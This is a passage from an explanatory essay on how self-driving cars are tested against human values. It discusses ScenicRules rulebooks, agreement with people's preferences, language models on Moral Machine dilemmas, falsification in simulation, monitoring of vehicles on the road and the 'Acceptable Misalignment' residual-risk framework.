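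*ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, but the 2021 results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When people were almost evenly split, the rulebook with the decision tree matched the majority in 57 per cent of pairs, little better than chance. When more than nine in ten people chose the same video, it still failed to match them in 13 per cent of pairs, which points to a fault in the rules or their order.

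### Pedestrians who come too close

One scenario in the data shows how hard such a fault can be to diagnose. Several pedestrians come very close to the car. The default rulebook favours evasive manoeuvres such as changing lane, because it ranks safety-enhancing rules about clearance above predictability. Most people preferred the car to hold its course. *ScenicRules* explains that the pedestrians, not the car, had reduced the distance. The order tuned for this scenario therefore ranks predictability above clearance.

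Fixing this by changing the order is risky because the car would then also hold its course when its own driving had brought it too close to someone. *ScenicRules* suggests a better solution, which is to distinguish breaches the car causes from those others cause.

The required distance may also be too large, as Helou and colleagues concluded from a similar case in their 2021 study. A car changed lane to keep away from pedestrians who were not on the road, and none of the 14 people who compared the videos preferred this. The study did not ask participants for their reasons, and it recommends that future studies do so. Participants watched complete videos, so they knew how each manoeuvre ended. A car has to decide while a pedestrian might still step in front of it, which is a reason to keep more distance than people ask for in hindsight.

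### What agreement leaves untested

The comparison with people's preferences tested only 15 of the 19 rules. It left out the rules on progress and comfort because viewers find it difficult to judge speed and comfort from a simulated video. *ScenicRules* argues that including these rules would not have reduced agreement, since they have the lowest priority. Rules at the bottom can indeed only break ties, but the test cannot show whether these rules belong there, which is one of the main questions in conflict-sensitive design. Several of the experts interviewed about the cyclist on the narrow road would have let smoother traffic outweigh a road marking, which this order forbids.

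The data could not have settled that case anyway, because they contain no bicycles. They also contain no traffic lights, stop signs or bad weather, and the other road users never react to the car. All the participants had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, so the study left out people who only walk or cycle.

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, a small study by Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), shows that a high score can mean little. Their program ranks trajectories by safety, then by how close they end to the destination, then by length. Its rankings matched 124 of 146 votes from 21 people, or 84.9 per cent. The score did not change when the researchers put closeness to the destination above safety, because in none of the seven scenarios did the safer trajectory end further from the destination. The test therefore could not distinguish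 a car that puts safety first from one that would hit someone to get closer to its destination. Pohl and colleagues propose adding scenarios in which these aims conflict. The search for conflicts that Rakow and colleagues recommend would be a good way to find them.

A rulebook can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. *ScenicRules* tried a different definition of which vehicles count as in front of the car and which count as beside it. This changed the preferred trajectory in only 23 pairs but changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 cases. Agreement rose from 81.0 to 81.6 per cent. Two versions of a rulebook can therefore score almost the same on these scenarios and still behave differently on a new road.

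A percentage also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. The random forest had the highest agreement of the 2021 models, but in one pair it favoured hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 people chose the opposite. The rulebook got this pair right because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as the worst violation. In another pair, the rulebook preferred a trajectory that passed much too close to a vehicle over one that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and all 14 people disagreed. Both errors count equally towards the total, although only the first involves a collision that could kill someone. Researchers should therefore report agreement on collisions separately.

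More recent data sets focus on difficult cases. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects pairs in which a rule-based score and people's preferences are likely to differ, for instance because a human driver went slowly for a good reason. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to identify which rules matter in each scene. It was tested on 862 *DriveCritic* pairs, after those without a clear preference were removed. Removing them makes the score easier to interpret but probably also excludes many of the value conflicts.

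### Language models and the Moral Machine

Some researchers test judgement without involving a vehicle at all. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models in 75 configurations, with sizes from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Most configurations answered 10,000 generated scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering did 5,000. For each of the survey's nine factors, such as age or the number of people, Takemoto calculated how much the factor changed the model's choices. The result was then compared with the figure for the human players:

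D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m is the model's figure for a factor and h is the human figure. A smaller distance, D, means the model's figures are closer to the average player's.

Larger models agreed more closely. The distance was proportional to the model's size raised to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length also agreed more closely, especially small ones.

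The average player is a poor standard, so a model with a short distance does not necessarily judge well. German law requires driverless vehicles to ignore age, but a model that did so would have a distance of at least 0.49, the strength of the players' preference for the young, even if it matched them on everything else. To reach a distance of zero, a model would also have to share the players' preference for executives over homeless people. Takemoto makes clear that the measure compares models with the survey's mostly Western respondents, not with a universal moral standard.

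Agreement with human judgements is even weaker evidence of how a model would drive. The models chose from written descriptions and did not have to detect a pedestrian or control a car, so a model could match the survey perfectly and still leave a cyclist only half a metre when overtaking. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether a shorter distance leads to better judgement in practice.

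### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers use falsification to check whether a vehicle does what its rules prescribe. They search simulated scenarios for cases in which the system violates its specification. *ScenicRules* describes its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that accepts ranges in place of fixed values, so a single program can cover many situations. In one example, another car travels at any speed from 7 to 10 metres per second.

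The search software picks a value from each range, runs the simulation, scores the result against the rulebook and uses the score to choose the next values. This method, called a multi-armed bandit, balances returning to values that produced serious violations against trying new ones. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) had already combined it with rulebooks.

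The benchmark contains 200 common scenarios. Half have two other cars, and the other half add a pedestrian. They come from 4,848 possible combinations of positions and manoeuvres, and were chosen so that every omitted combination differs from a chosen one in at most two features. Another 27 scenarios are near-accidents based on collision reports that companies filed with the California DMV. A language model translated the reports into Scenic, and people corrected its output. Each scenario is run 30 times at about 20 seconds per run, so testing one driving program takes 6,810 runs, or about 38 hours if they run one after another.

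Each run receives an error value, which is the sum of the weights of all the rules the car broke. A rule's weight is 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In the paper's example, avoiding collisions ranks highest, a second rule comes below it, and two rules share the lowest rank, so the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that has a collision and also passes too close to a vehicle on its right, which breaks one of the lowest rules, gets 8 + 1 = 9 out of a possible 14, or 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

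These weights preserve the priority order, since a collision counts for more than breaking all three other rules. But they don't reflect how badly the car broke each rule, so a scraped bumper and a fatal crash both add 8.

*ScenicRules* tested two simple driving programs, one that follows a given path and one that learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator. A counterexample is a run in which the car breaks at least one rule.

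| Scenarios | Driving program | Counterexamples | Average error value (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, cars only | Path-following | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, cars only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Path-following | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Path-following | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
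| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Path-following | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

Breaking even a minor rule counts as a counterexample, so a rate of 97.7 per cent does not mean that the car crashed in nearly every run. Whether the car breaks some rules, such as staying near the centre of the lane, also depends on where someone sets the threshold. Because the search is designed to find violations, the rates do not predict how often a car would break rules in ordinary traffic. The error value is more informative. In near-accidents between vehicles, the two programs had similar rates of counterexamples, but the path-following program's average error value was almost twice as high.

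Counting counterexamples is misleading for value conflicts, because when every option breaks some rule, every run is a counterexample, however well the car drives. *ScenicRules* describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. The benchmark's definition would count this sensible manoeuvre as a failure. A fairer measure would compare each run with the best one possible in the same situation. With the weights above, a run with an error value of 4 is faultless if no driver could have done better, but even an error value of 1 is a mistake if the car could have obeyed every rule. Finding the best possible run takes more computing time, but the test cannot distinguish bad driving from a hard situation without it.

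The results show that the benchmark can expose failures in simple programs, but not how a commercial robotaxi would perform. *WM-Cov* (2026) points out that a collision found with one planner may not occur with another. It also warns that simulators that generate their own traffic can produce duplicate or physically unrealistic cases.

A long search without failures would not prove much either. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random tests, even over very many simulated miles, are not sufficient evidence unless developers can show which situations the tests covered. The common scenarios in *ScenicRules* include every manoeuvre on its list, but the only road users on that list are cars and pedestrians, so even complete coverage of the list includes no bicycles.

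For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The companies combine simulation with tests on hardware, closed tracks and public roads, because software simulation alone cannot reveal hardware faults or delays. How to determine when the evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough remains unresolved. Values make this harder, because engineers can measure braking distance on a test track but not whether a cyclist on an ordinary street feels safe.

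### Tests, logs and complaints after release

Rakow and colleagues propose turning each conflict that developers have found into a test case, whether it came from a formal model or an incident on the road. Developers can rerun the test whenever they change the software, to check whether the vehicle still resolves the conflict as intended.

They should also vary the details, because a car can handle a replay of one incident correctly and fail in a slightly different one. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed an update meant to prevent this. For the cyclist on the narrow street, they should therefore test different speeds, road widths and weather, and specify what counts as a good result in each case.

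Tests will miss some conflicts, so Rakow and colleagues also propose monitoring vehicles on the road. The vehicle logs its own state and its surroundings, and people report behaviour that bothers them, either immediately or later. Developers compare the reports with the log. An automatic check of traffic law, such as the monitor from the Chinese competition, would not replace these reports, because a lawful overtake can still intimidate people.

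It is hard to know what to log. If a cyclist complains about a close pass and the log contains only distance and speed, developers may find nothing unusual. The conflict model can help them decide what else to record, because it identifies the goals, beliefs and actions that contribute to a conflict. After the complaint, they might start logging the light, the state of the road and any spray, but they cannot recover those details for the original incident.

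Developers can learn much more from complaints about what kinds of problem exist than about how common they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet overtakes 100,000 cyclists a day and frightens 1 per cent of them, and that one in 500 of those complains. The company would get two complaints a day about 1,000 frightening overtakes. Many cyclists would not know which company to contact, or would assume that nobody would listen. Developers should therefore use complaints to decide what to search for in the vehicles' logs. If a cyclist mentions spray, for example, developers can search for every close pass on a wet road and find out how often it happens.

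### Goal patterns

Monitoring also requires a standard for deciding when a vehicle has neglected a value. Rakow and colleagues suggest the goal patterns mentioned earlier as a partial answer. In their example, the vehicle must put the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the total distance, which a computer can easily check from a log.

A vehicle can satisfy the pattern and still serve the environment badly. Suppose a 20-kilometre journey has 12 kilometres of open road, where putting the environment first saves 5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and 8 kilometres of city traffic, where it saves 40. Two cars make the trip:

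| Car | Puts the environment first | Share of the distance | Saving | Satisfies the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the open road | 60% | 60 g | Yes |
| B | In the city | 40% | 320 g | No |

Car B saves more than five times as much as car A but fails the test. A manufacturer that optimised its cars for the pattern would build car A, which makes the effort where it costs and achieves the least. In this case, measuring the emissions directly would solve the problem.

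A quota does not suit values that concern individuals. Saving emissions on one road can make up for waste on another, but leaving plenty of room for one cyclist does not compensate the next one for a frightening overtake. A car that gave 51 cyclists out of 100 a wide gap would meet a requirement of more than half and could still intimidate the other 49. It might also leave wide gaps only where the road is broad and doing so does not slow the car down. For these values, a pattern should set a minimum for every encounter, with narrow exceptions, and count only the situations in which the value conflicts with another goal.

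### Acceptable misalignment

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) argues that nobody can fully align an autonomous system with human values, for four reasons. No authority that chooses the values can represent everyone. A short list of values is open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions. Systems will therefore sometimes act against people's values, and developers should ask under what conditions this is acceptable.

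The paper compares the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so designers limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. The risk that remains after such precautions is called residual risk. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that this risk is acceptable, but does not fully define the term. For van Lier and colleagues, it has to meet three conditions:

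- **Limited:** There are credible limits to the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms accumulate.
- **Justified:** The developers can defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or compensation.
- **Modifiable:** People can revise the assessment when conditions change, as when hotter summers make playground equipment burn children.

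Some of the four reasons support the claim of impossibility better than others. If a passenger wants the car to overtake immediately and the cyclist wants it to wait, no car can satisfy both. But the difficulty of encoding values shows only that the task is hard. A car could comply almost perfectly with a specific rule, such as a minimum passing distance, even though it can never satisfy everyone's values. The practical conclusion requires only that failures are likely to remain, which engineers would accept.

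The paper overstates the difference when it presents its approach as a shift away from maximising alignment, because its first condition still requires developers to reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible. The approach adds that developers should not release the system if their best effort is not good enough.

The conditions are useful because they can rule out some driving practices, such as passing cyclists closely at low speed to save passengers a few seconds. The physical risk of each pass may be small, but someone who cycles to work along a street full of such cars could experience hundreds of these passes a year, so the harm accumulates. Passengers benefit from a risk that cyclists bear and never agreed to. The practice therefore fails the second condition even if nobody is ever injured. Measuring how often the car's choices match people's preferences would not have revealed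 this.

The rest of the proposal is harder to apply to cars. Van Lier and colleagues wrote mainly about robots that keep learning new skills. They propose introducing these robots in stages, as a social experiment similar to the trial of a new medicine. A robot would first work in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where it is clear whom it affects and staff can supervise it. A public street has no such boundary, and cyclists cannot decline to be overtaken by a robotaxi the way patients can decline to join a trial. Companies can limit the harm by starting with few cars, low speeds and a small area, but the cyclists still have not consented. The closest substitute for their consent is probably approval by an elected authority that also hears from cyclists.

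The conditions also contain no numbers, so a company could see its results and then call whatever risk it found "limited". To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to make commitments before release, such as setting a maximum rate of close passes on wet roads and disabling such overtakes if the logs show a higher rate. Cyclists could then accept or dispute a specific figure.
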